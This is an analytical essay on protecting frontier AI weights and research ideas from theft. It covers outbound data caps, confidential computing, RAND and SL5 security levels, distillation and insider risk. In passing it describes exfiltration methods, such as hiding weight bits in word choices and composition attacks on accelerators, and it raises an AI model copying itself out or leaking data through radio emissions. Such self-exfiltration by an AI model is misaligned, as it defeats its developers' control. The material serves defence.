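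The queries are also hard to detect. Suppose a company collects 5 billion tokens in 5 million exchanges. Each exchange averages 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, the length of an ordinary question and answer. If the company spreads the exchanges across 10,000 accounts over a year, each account averages fewer than two a day. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo in April had already described the use of proxy accounts to avoid detection.

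Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording queries and answers to look for suspicious patterns, and using AI to screen prompts before the model answers them. Developers can also verify their customers' identities. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but a rival can respond by disguising itself better. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the U.S. government's plan would frighten China's AI companies.

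The agencies' figures measure how much text the companies collected, not how much their models improved. A few billion tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a large model from scratch, though good answers to hard problems are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages. The copy also usually remains weaker than the original. Guarding the weights is therefore still worthwhile, but even a developer that guards them perfectly will lose some of its lead to distillation.

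### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels (Faisal 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Companies at SL3 should be able to keep out criminal gangs, but not a capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

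Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because an outsider can't check most of the measures that SL3 requires. It is a much weaker defence against the main charge, because Anthropic had conceded in its own August risk report, as Faisal notes, that it did not adequately protect its models from the level of Claude Opus 4 upwards. It said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown flaws. It added that no other leading developer met that standard either.

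The evidence about OpenAI is thinner because it comes from the newspaper's sources and Rosen. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders could help explain a rating just below SL3. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees who already have access to sensitive resources, and the exclusion may cover some of them.

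Anthropic used to make a stronger promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. It committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because a developer that acts alone may fall behind. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the revised policy recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, up to and including the CEO, and meet RAND's SL4, the level that should stop most state operations.

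The argument about competitors has some force because better security does slow research. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen's list of what the companies need includes cutting systems off from outside networks, stricter control of suppliers and less access for staff. But a developer whose weights are stolen also loses its lead, so it has good reason to pay for some of these measures even if nobody else does. The public shares the danger from a stolen model but has no say in what the developer spends on security. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued that the companies should be required to do much more.

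Attackers don't always need a state's resources to break into an AI developer's systems. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme. The break-in doesn't prove that they could have reached the weights, but an OC4 operation would have far more people and time to go further.

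AI companies have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies to defend against state espionage, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

### No standard to build to

A developer that wants to do better has no established standard to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation examined the most widely used security standards and found that nobody had written them with AI training in mind. They don't treat weights or checkpoints as special assets, for instance, and rarely cover the radio emissions that TEMPEST specialists worry about, except in classified buildings. Guo and Tomlinson likewise conclude that standards and good practices for AI data centres are lacking. Their draft identifies several gaps:

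- Ordinary access checks control which functions a program may call, but a prompt can ask a model for almost anything.
- If an accelerator's memory isn't properly cleared after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left.
- Clusters are so large and fast that operators struggle to log events and spot unusual ones in time.
- Demand for AI hardware has produced a hurried and poorly secured supply chain, with production concentrated in few places.

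The draft mostly recommends existing remedies, such as checking every user and device continuously instead of trusting whatever is inside the network, and requiring human approval before a new model goes into service. It also recommends confidential computing, but doesn't discuss the memory bus attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2025. These are sensible starting points, but an assessor couldn't use them to decide whether a data centre had reached SL4. The draft leaves buildings, power, cooling and staff vetting to a separate project.

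Until there is a standard, the Foundation for American Innovation suggests starting with NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI hardware needs something different. It also suggests giving checkpoint storage and the management network some of the strictest protection in the building.

Developers are building data centres without waiting for a security standard. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the 2025 report that TIME described, warned that dozens of data centres could prove impossible to upgrade to the security they need.

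## Applying these lessons to serving AI models

Serving a model should be easier to secure than training one, because the weights are fixed and the machines only have to run the model. During training, the weights change at every step and engineers keep changing the software. Serving machines are more like a flight computer or a hardware security module (HSM) than a research cluster.

### Why serving is the easier task

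Once a model is finished, no one needs write access to its weights. The serving software can be small, because it only has to load the weights, read requests and produce answers. The traffic is also tiny compared with the weights. An answer of 1,000 tokens is roughly 4 kilobytes, so a model with 2 terabytes of weights is as large as about 500 million such answers. A link that is fast enough for answers can therefore be far too slow for stealing the model.

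Commercial services make these assumptions harder to meet, though some features are less of a problem than they seem. A request of a million tokens is only about 4 megabytes, and it travels inwards, so it doesn't require a faster link out. But services often save the model's intermediate results after it reads a long document, to avoid repeating the work for the next question. These results can be thousands of times larger than the text, so they have to stay inside the protected area. Pictures and video generated by the model are a bigger problem because they have to be sent out.

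Many models also use tools, for instance to search the web or run programs. The customer's own computer can run these tools, so the protected machines don't need an internet connection, which would undo most of their isolation. The model sends out a short written command, and the customer's computer carries it out and returns the result as a new request. The protected machines still handle only text. However, a long task may need hundreds of these exchanges, and a web page may contain instructions that an attacker wrote for the model.

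Frequent releases are harder to reconcile with a fixed system. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, recommends making the program that loads and runs models generic, so that the owner can replace the weights without changing the program. This works only while new models share the old ones' basic design. If a new model needs new software, the owner has to repeat the checks on that software, and users have to keep using the older model until then.

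### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026 RAND published a design for a *secure inference data centre*, a building that only serves trained models. RAND designed it to reach SL5 and says owners could build one today with proven technologies. Two years earlier, RAND had judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The new design seems to make SL5 achievable mostly by giving up things an ordinary data centre does.

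It divides the system into strict partitions, joins them with data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for the messages that cross between partitions. A simple system of this kind might handle a request as follows:

1. An outer partition checks who sent the request and rejects anything except text of a permitted length.
2. The request crosses a diode into the partition that holds the weights and accelerators.
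3. The model writes an answer. Nobody can log in to this partition remotely.
4. The answer crosses a second diode into another partition, which checks its format and sends it to the customer.

The second diode is the only way out of the partition that holds the weights, so the owner can concentrate on guarding it. But a diode can't distinguish an answer from a piece of the weights, so security also depends on the protocols, which specify what messages each partition may send and in what order. A proof could show, for example, that no sequence of requests makes the inner partition send anything except an answer. Without such a proof, an attacker might find a harmful combination of permitted messages, as Bond did with the commands of IBM's HSM.

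In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, designers start with what the data centre is for, include only the features it needs, and carry those decisions down to the hardware, using formal methods for the most critical parts. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), by Comer of RAND and Young, a consultant, describes a similar exercise. Comer and Young began with the losses the owner wants to prevent rather than a list of known attacks. They then wrote down every step in running the data centre, removed as many steps as possible, and defined what each remaining part must and must not do.

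Suppose the loss is that someone obtains the weights. Sending a broken accelerator back to its manufacturer could cause this, since the device might still hold data. The designers could add a procedure for wiping it, but it would be simpler to destroy every broken accelerator on site.

The right-hand column of this table gives the likely reasons for Comer and Young's main decisions:

| Question | Decision | Likely benefit |
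|---|---|---|
| Availability | Users accept delays and interruptions | Staff can stop the service to investigate a problem |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No remote logins, and fewer flaws to find |
| Type of design | Custom, for one purpose | No unused features for attackers to exploit |
| Deliveries | Restricted | Fewer chances to bring in altered hardware |
| People | As few as possible on site | Fewer potential insiders |

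The history of Linux and of the commercial products evaluated under the Orange Book supports the conclusion that adding security controls to a general-purpose system has limited benefits.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. National security is the natural fit, because intelligence analysts already work on isolated networks. Emergency response is a less obvious choice, because emergency services need answers quickly and a centre serving them couldn't accept the delays and interruptions that Comer and Young allow.

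RAND also urges organisations to start work on detailed designs and prototypes. Until someone builds a prototype and attacks it, the evidence for the design comes from how well its separate parts have held up elsewhere. Data diodes and small verified programs have good records, but it is much harder to show that the accelerators and the software that drives them are secure.

### How long it takes to steal a model through a slow link

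An *outbound limit* caps how much data can leave the place where the weights are kept. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its links. The owner therefore doesn't have to predict the method of attack, and the limit applies equally to a spy, a piece of malware and an AI model that tries to copy itself out.

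A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. The time to send it is

size ÷ speed = 16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds,

or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second it takes a thousand times as long, about 185 days. The last column below shows how many answers the link can carry at once if each token takes 4 bytes and each user receives 50 tokens a second.

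| Speed of the link | Time to steal 2 terabytes | The same model compressed to an eighth | Simultaneous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 5.6 hours | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 2.3 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 23 days | 625 |

A very strict limit is therefore possible for a service with a few hundred analysts, but not for one that serves millions of people from a single site.

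The limit has to be in hardware to be worth much, because an attacker who takes over the servers could switch off a software limit. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force that includes engineers from AI companies, calls for a hardware cap on data leaving the systems that hold the weights. It describes the cap as the last line of defence if monitoring fails, and says it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs its users need. Otherwise, the owner needs other controls.

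### What weakens an outbound limit

**Compression.** A thief doesn't need a perfect copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a theft from a server that answers public requests, and assumes that the defenders have a fixed chance of noticing on each day. Compression helps the thief because a shorter theft gives them fewer chances to notice. Suppose that chance is 2 percent a day. A thief who needs *T* days finishes undetected with probability

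0.98^*T*.

This is about 2 percent for 185 days but 63 percent for 23 days. An owner who bases the limit on the file's full size will therefore badly overestimate its protection.

Defenders can use compression too. Ordinary text is easier to compress than weights, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers and lowering the limit to match. If answers shrink to a tenth of their size, a link of 100 kilobits per second can still serve 625 people, and stealing the compressed model takes 231 days instead of 23. The owner doesn't have to trust the compression program, because the hardware counts the bits whatever they contain.

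The same paper suggests a more extreme arrangement, in which the most capable model never writes to users. A weaker model outside the protected area responds to users and sends questions to the stronger one, which answers in very few bits. Ten yes-or-no answers need only ten bits, and at ten bits per request an attacker would need 1.6 trillion requests to extract 2 terabytes. The weaker model still has to write the final text, so this suits problems where a few hints are enough.

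A limit on one link doesn't slow copying through the others. If ten sites hold the same model and each can send 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and have the whole file in 18.5 days. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that Claude's weights go to many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The weights may also be able to leave each building by other routes, such as a management network, a backup link or a disk in someone's bag.

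MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) is about checking whether countries are keeping to an agreement on AI. It similarly concludes that devices that watch a data centre's network traffic are effective only if they see all or nearly all of it.

**Legitimate answers.** The limit on outgoing data has to be high enough for the busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity at night. If users need only 30 percent of a 1-megabit link on average, a thief can use the other 70 percent to steal the compressed model in 33 days without slowing anyone down. The owner can reduce this risk by comparing the outgoing data with the number of requests, since heavy traffic is suspicious when nobody is asking questions.

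A more careful thief hides the data inside the answers themselves. The time then depends on how much of the text can carry hidden data:

time = compressed size ÷ (speed of outgoing text × hidden share).

Suppose one percent of the outgoing text can carry stolen data and the compressed model is 250 gigabytes. Stealing the model from a small service that constantly sends 1 megabit of text per second would take more than six years. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day would leak 10 gigabytes of the model a day and lose all of it in 25 days. Large services therefore need to check the content of their answers as well as measure the volume.

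An outbound limit also can't protect anything small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that research ideas are compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A 50-kilobyte description of a new training method would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in less than half a second, and an encryption key would take far less time. The limit doesn't stop distillation either, since every answer a rival collects is legitimate traffic.

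### Checking answers for hidden weights

A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next word and picks one partly at random. An attacker who controls the server can pick the words to encode data instead, for example by using "large" for zero and "big" for one. The answer still reads normally, but an accomplice with an ordinary customer account can decode the hidden bits.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's answers on a second server that the owner trusts. The model chooses its words partly at random, but the random choices come from a starting number called a seed, so the second server can repeat them and should get the same words. The words sometimes differ even when neither server has been tampered with, because tiny rounding differences can change which word the model chooses.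 Rinberg and colleagues measured these differences so that the checker could allow for them. They tested the method on models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, much smaller than the largest commercial ones, and found that strong protection could add very little cost.

A patient attacker can stay within the normal rate of disagreement by hiding only a few bits in each answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore combines the evidence from many answers in a running score that rises after a mismatch and falls after a match. This example is simpler than the paper's method but works on the same principle.

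Suppose 10 percent of an honest server's answers contain a mismatch. The score starts at 1. The checker multiplies it by 2 after each answer with a mismatch and by 8/9 after each answer without one. For an honest server, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem in probability then guarantees that the chance of it *ever* reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the checking continues. If an attacker's hidden data raises the mismatch rate to 20 percent, the score typically reaches 1,000 after about 160 answers.

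Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested their version on four models. One of their two attacks hides data only where two words are almost equally likely. Honest servers also tend to differ there, so this attack is harder to catch than the other, but it can send less data.

The guarantee about false alarms holds only if the rate of honest mismatches on the trusted server is a good guide to the rate on the server under test. A software update or a different type of accelerator could change the rate. The owner also has to keep the attacker from controlling the trusted server, which is harder if both servers run the same software. This method seems most useful together with an outbound limit. The limit slows the theft, and the checks make defenders more likely to notice it in time.

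### How Anthropic uses outbound limits

Anthropic has introduced limits of this kind, which it called preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes them among more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until a thief with deep access to its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being caught. Unusual traffic can also trigger an automatic block.

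To set the limits, Anthropic's engineers had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which made suspicious transfers easier to spot even before the limits were strict. The company also saw the limits as preparation for moving the weights to air-gapped networks, if that becomes necessary.

Anthropic gave no figures for the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Under the same programme, employees who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their access expired automatically.

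### Releasing the weights only to approved software

An outbound limit slows a thief who has already reached the weights. Confidential computing can keep the building's owner, or an attacker who controls its servers, from reaching them at all. Computing with encrypted numbers isn't yet practical at this scale, so the aim is to decrypt the weights only inside a hardware-shielded area called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE).

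Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the weights get there:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them on ordinary disks. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The approved program starts inside the TEE and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
3. The hardware signs an attestation report that identifies the program and includes its public key.
4. The key service checks the report. If it comes from genuine hardware running an approved program, the service encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it back.
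5. The program recovers the key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The key service is an obvious target. If it runs in the developer's ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can change the rules and request the key, even if the encryption and attestation work as intended. RAND's two highest levels effectively require the key service to run inside a TEE as well, so that the key never exists outside one. Owners of especially dangerous models can also keep the service offline except when a server needs to load the model.

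Attackers can also exploit old software, as they can with verified boot. If the approved program turns out to have a flaw, the developer has to both replace it and remove the flawed version from the approved list. Checking the reports correctly is apparently difficult in general. VentureBeat cites a survey on confidential computing in which 84 percent of respondents had problems doing so.

The approved program must also contain only what its developers think it contains. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone who relies on the program inspect its source code, then using reproducible builds to confirm that the running program came from that source. They also suggest using as few outside components as possible.

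A thief may still want the encrypted file in case someone later breaks the encryption or the key service, so outbound limits are worth applying to encrypted copies too.

### What the main processor still has to do

A server's main processor runs the operating system and passes work to the accelerators. In the most secure arrangement, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, so the main processor passes along data it can't read. NVIDIA's chips use a weaker arrangement. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that their protection requires a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Software in that virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator.

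The developer therefore has to trust both the main processor and NVIDIA's hardware with the weights. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 broke into this sort of protected virtual machine, so a technician with a cheap circuit board might not need to attack the accelerator.

Thiergart and colleagues list several gaps between commercial accelerators and SL5:

- On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, keeping the host computer out of the accelerator's memory and checking the accelerator's code both depend on the main processor's TEE. The draft standard wants the accelerator to control these itself.
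- Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. RAND's benchmark requires protection against them.
- Nothing prevents *composition attacks*, in which a compromised host combines operations that are each permitted in order to get data out.

To see how a composition attack might work, suppose an accelerator must accept one command that copies data between two areas of its memory and another that sends the finished answer to the host. A compromised host could use the first command to copy part of the weights into the space for the answer, then use the second to collect it.

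A research design called Ascend-CC addresses this by having the accelerator's firmware check the order of the operations. Ascend-CC also removes the main processor from the trusted computing base (TCB). Designing such features into a commercial chip takes years, so Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being planned.

The links between accelerators need protection too, because one model usually runs on several. NVIDIA left these links unencrypted in the eight-chip mode of its older Hopper systems to gain speed. Blackwell encrypts them for up to eight chips, and NVIDIA reports up to 98 percent of unprotected speed. This is the best case, but it suggests that speed is no longer a good reason to leave confidential computing off. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack of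 72 accelerators and 36 main processors. The main processors are inside the protected area, so the developer still has to trust them.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) found that customers can switch on NVIDIA's system easily, but researchers studying it face proprietary parts and undocumented functions. A developer who uses these chips relies largely on the manufacturer's claims, as buyers of closed HSMs do.

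Confidential computing is still useful for serving models. It should stop a remote attacker who has taken over the host's operating system, which is probably a more common problem than a technician tampering with the hardware. A guarded building with few staff can deal with much of the physical risk.

### Which parts of the software can have proofs

The software that serves a model is too large to verify as a whole, but its most critical parts can be small. The program that checks incoming requests, the protocol between partitions and the rules for releasing the key that decrypts the weights all have fairly clear specifications. For example, the specification might require the key service never to release the key without a valid report from an approved program. These parts resemble the cryptographic code that Microsoft and Amazon already verify.

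The central security property for a served model is that its weights can affect what leaves the system only through the choice of words in an answer. Complete noninterference between the weights and the outside world is impossible, because the answers are supposed to depend on the weights. Rushby's encryption device has the same problem, since its secrets must affect the output but only through the encryptor. Proving the property for a model would rule out a program that copies the weights straight into the output. The owner would still need to limit the length and timing of answers, which can also carry information.

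To prove such a property, someone has to analyse the *kernels*, which here are small programs that do the arithmetic on the accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining many steps into a few larger "fused" kernels and verifying that these can't leak data, either alone or in sequence. The host would then have fewer pieces to combine in a composition attack. Developers could do this without the chip manufacturer's help, but it may make their software more complicated, and they might have to repeat much of the work for a model with a different design.

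In a data centre that serves only one kind of model, replacing a general-purpose framework such as PyTorch with a small program may take less work than verifying the framework. The accelerator's driver is harder to replace, since it has to match proprietary hardware. If the driver stays unverified, the owner can put it in a partition where a flaw does limited damage, as HACMS did with the helicopter's camera software. This partitioning helps only if the accelerator prevents the driver from reading the weights.

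Proofs of this kind don't show that a model's answers are safe. Verified software could run a model exactly as its developer intended and still return an answer that helps someone build a weapon, because nobody has written a specification that separates every dangerous answer from every harmless one.

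## Applying these lessons to AI training and research

Training is harder to protect than serving, partly because researchers change their code every day. If a security review takes a month, the code is out of date before the reviewers finish.

Training also needs a steady supply of text, pictures and programs from outside, and anyone who can publish a web page may be able to plant something harmful in that data. Researchers also need to study the numbers inside a running model to work out how it reaches its answers, which is called *mechanistic interpretability*. They couldn't do this on a system that only lets short answers out. Finally, a training run too big for one data centre may have to spread across several, which then have to exchange far more data than a link slow enough to protect the weights can carry.

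### The SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard is a detailed attempt to deal with these problems. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, which began work a year earlier. About 100 people take part in the technical work. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, though the people listed don't necessarily endorse all of it.

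The task force aims to let developers switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit that runs the project. The task force doesn't expect developers to adopt SL5 at once. The draft aims to give them the option to switch in 2028 or 2029, so it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips.

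Its main scenario is a company whose AI models are close to doing all of its research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could more easily accept a network that no customer can reach.

The draft adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and most of its measures have a long history:

| Measure | Older practice | Change for AI |
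|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Separate military networks for each classification | Covers training, research and internal use of models, including in city offices |
| Weight enclaves | Isolated sections of a network | A hardware cap on outgoing data; each enclave stays in one building |
| Signed code only | Lists of approved programs | Extends to every program that runs on an enclave's accelerators |
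| Encrypted disks | Carrying data across an air gap by hand | Moves weights and training updates between enclaves |
| Shielded facilities | Intelligence agencies' secure rooms (ICD 705, TEMPEST) | The company accredits its own rooms; the racks inside have shielding too |
| Staff levels | Government clearances | Five private levels, which depend on access to models |
| Two-person rules | Dual authorisation | A designated custodian takes part in every operation on the weights |
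| Screening of outside data | Malware scanning and cross-domain guards | Poisoned training data counts as malware |

### Working inside the air gap

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco has an idea for a better training method. Under the draft, she would work in a shielded office on the air-gapped network. She could write a program there, or have an AI model write it, and try it on a less sensitive model in a confined environment. To use it on the most capable model, she would have to send it for testing and signing. The program would then run inside a weight enclave, and the results would come back through the capped link.

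This design lets most code change quickly and reserves the slow checks for code that touches the weights. It suits interpretability research least, because that work needs direct access to the weights and the draft bans interactive programming in the enclaves. The draft also sets no time limit for approvals. Thirty ten-minute experiments would fit into an afternoon, but they would take six weeks if each one had to wait a working day for approval.

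The cap also restricts what researchers can get out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave, or sending out only summaries. The protected model could also write a plan for an experiment for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

The whole network would not meet Shirey's definition of air-gapped, because encrypted links connect its sites. Each link needs two encryptors from different suppliers.

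### Training at several sites

Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly over a network. Anything too large for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted disks, which would make training across sites very difficult. If each training step takes ten seconds, the accelerators exchange results 8,640 times a day, while a daily courier allows only one exchange.

Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative way around this. In *reinforcement learning*, a model improves by attempting a task many times and learning from the scores. Each site could do this separately for a day and then swap updates with the others by disk. The researchers don't claim that a model trained this way would be as good.

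They ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could be safe, even with several encryptors in a row. That question became harder to answer in December 2026, when AI companies disclosed weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Until there is a good answer, a developer that expects to need SL5 has a strong reason to build one very large site instead of several smaller ones, although this also gives a saboteur a single target.

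### Rooms and people

Some of the physical rules are stricter than those for ordinary secure rooms. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the shielded area need hardened, alarmed conduits even if the traffic is encrypted. The racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, partly because an advanced model might send radio signals by varying its own computing. Thiergart and colleagues consider this covert channel possible but cite no case of it.

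In another way the rules are weaker. A government official accredits a secure room for intelligence work, but the draft lets the company's own security chief or site manager accredit its building. This person may be under pressure to open the building on time. The draft lists the value of self-certification as an open question.

The staff levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary employees, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the US government's clearance questionnaire. From SenL-3 up, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their references. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

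Only custodians may enter a shielded area without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. The escort rule is hard to reconcile with the requirement that every computer on the air-gapped network be in a shielded area. A company with 500 researchers using that network would have to make them all custodians or have custodians escort them all day. Making them all custodians would defeat much of the purpose of having levels. A later version of the design will probably need separate rules for offices and for the rooms that hold the weights.

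Private vetting is also limited to records a company may lawfully see, so a company can't search government files for an applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are enough for SL5 and think the government may have to help. They also haven't settled how to vet foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois allow.

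Two-person rules, which split keys can enforce, partly make up for weak vetting. NIST advises rotating the pairs, which makes it harder for two people to plan a theft together.

### Poisoned data

Under the draft, outside data has to pass through these steps:

1. It arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
2. Automatic detectors look for poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.
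3. Anything suspicious goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample.
4. Data that passes moves to the internal network. The developer records which version of the detector checked it, so that a better one can check it again later.

A cross-domain guard can remove hidden code from a picture by rebuilding the picture in a simpler format. This doesn't work on poisoned text, because the harm may lie in the meaning of ordinary sentences.

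If a developer screens a billion documents with a detector that wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, about a million harmless documents go into quarantine. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of one person's work. If an attacker has planted 1,000 documents and the detector misses one in 20, about 50 still get through, which may be enough, depending on the attack.

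Thiergart and colleagues say that today's detectors can't stop a sophisticated attacker, but they still require screening and tell developers to invest in research. This seems reasonable, since screening should catch careless attacks, but a developer that follows every rule in the draft could still train on poisoned data. The draft also has no measures specific to a misaligned model acting as an insider, though many of its defences against states would restrict one too.

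### Research ideas are small

The cap on outgoing data barely protects research ideas, because they may be only a few lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and the difficulty of protecting it. Experts at their workshop said that an idea as important as the *attention mechanism*, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

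Such ideas are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind on ideas needs eight times as much computing for the same result. A thief who steals weights gets one model that works immediately, while a thief who steals ideas can use them to improve every model trained afterwards. Using the ideas, however, requires chips and engineers.

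Most of the 44 methods of attack in the RAND report also apply to weights. The six new ones include reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder, getting them to reveal secrets in conversation, and getting information from former employees. AI tools can also leak ideas. An internal coding assistant that can read every project may accidentally reveal one team's secret to another.

RAND's main defence is to divide ideas into compartments. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the five grades of attacker:

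| Level | Compartments | Examples of limits on staff and their work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | None | Private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Teams informally keep sensitive work to those who need it | Security training; exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names and access lists | Spot checks; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research |
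| ISL4 | Separate encryption, with barriers that the operating system enforces | Strict travel rules; reporting of relationships; remote work only from approved places |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on protected ideas; on-site living quarters |

Some of the less familiar measures are old counter-intelligence methods. At ISL4, staff have to take holidays, because a person who is hiding something may need to be at work every day to keep it hidden. The developer can also set a *canary trap* by putting a different false detail in each team's copy of a document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the team it came from.

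Compartments reduce the risk that a disloyal insider can leak a given idea. Suppose a developer has 300 researchers and ten important ideas, and each researcher has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal. If everyone knows every idea, the chance that at least one disloyal person knows a given idea is about 26 percent. If the developer assigns 30 researchers to each idea and keeps the groups separate, the chance falls to about 3 percent.

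The ISL5 rule would make it harder for researchers to combine ideas, which is often how they make progress. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, and under the rule nobody could work on both ideas in any pair. Secrecy about methods may also give a developer an excuse to tell the public less about its safety work.

A developer can choose different levels for different assets. For example, it could protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

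The levels rest mainly on the judgement of 20 experts, who agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 and the need for compartments. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielding and soundproofing essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. Nobody has tested a developer at ISL5. Real leaks provide some evidence for compartments, since Manning could copy so many diplomatic cables partly because they weren't divided up.

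### Would security cost a developer the race?

The main objection to these measures is that a developer adopting them would fall behind. Research would slow down, good staff would leave for companies with fewer rules, and a less careful competitor would end up with the most capable model.

Some of this argument comes from people who want SL5. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft came out, Thiergart (2025) said that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would make AI research prohibitively unproductive. She argued that government clearances take too long and that many of the developers' technical staff aren't US citizens. Few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The draft responds to these problems with private staff levels and city offices.

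Edher (2026), who works on infrastructure and security at Anthropic, made the engineering case against a full air gap in *So you think you can airgap? (No.)*, a talk at the BSidesSF security conference. According to a brief online account of the talk, he considers a true air gap impractical when researchers work remotely. He proposes limiting the rate of outbound traffic instead, since researchers' legitimate traffic needs only megabytes per second. Researchers can then stay connected even if the developer can't trust its own computers.

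Edher's argument is supported by practical experience, since Anthropic already uses limits on outbound data. But at a megabyte per second, a thief could still take a 2-terabyte model in 23 days, or a copy compressed to an eighth of that size in three days. The design also leaves researchers' computers, and the ideas on them, open to attack from the internet.

Edher and the SL5 draft both call for a cap around the weights, but they differ mainly on whether the research network outside it needs an air gap. Edher's design seems like the better tradeoff for a developer concerned only with protecting weights from attackers less capable than a top state operation. The case for an air gap is much stronger if the developer also wants to keep its ideas from a capable state.

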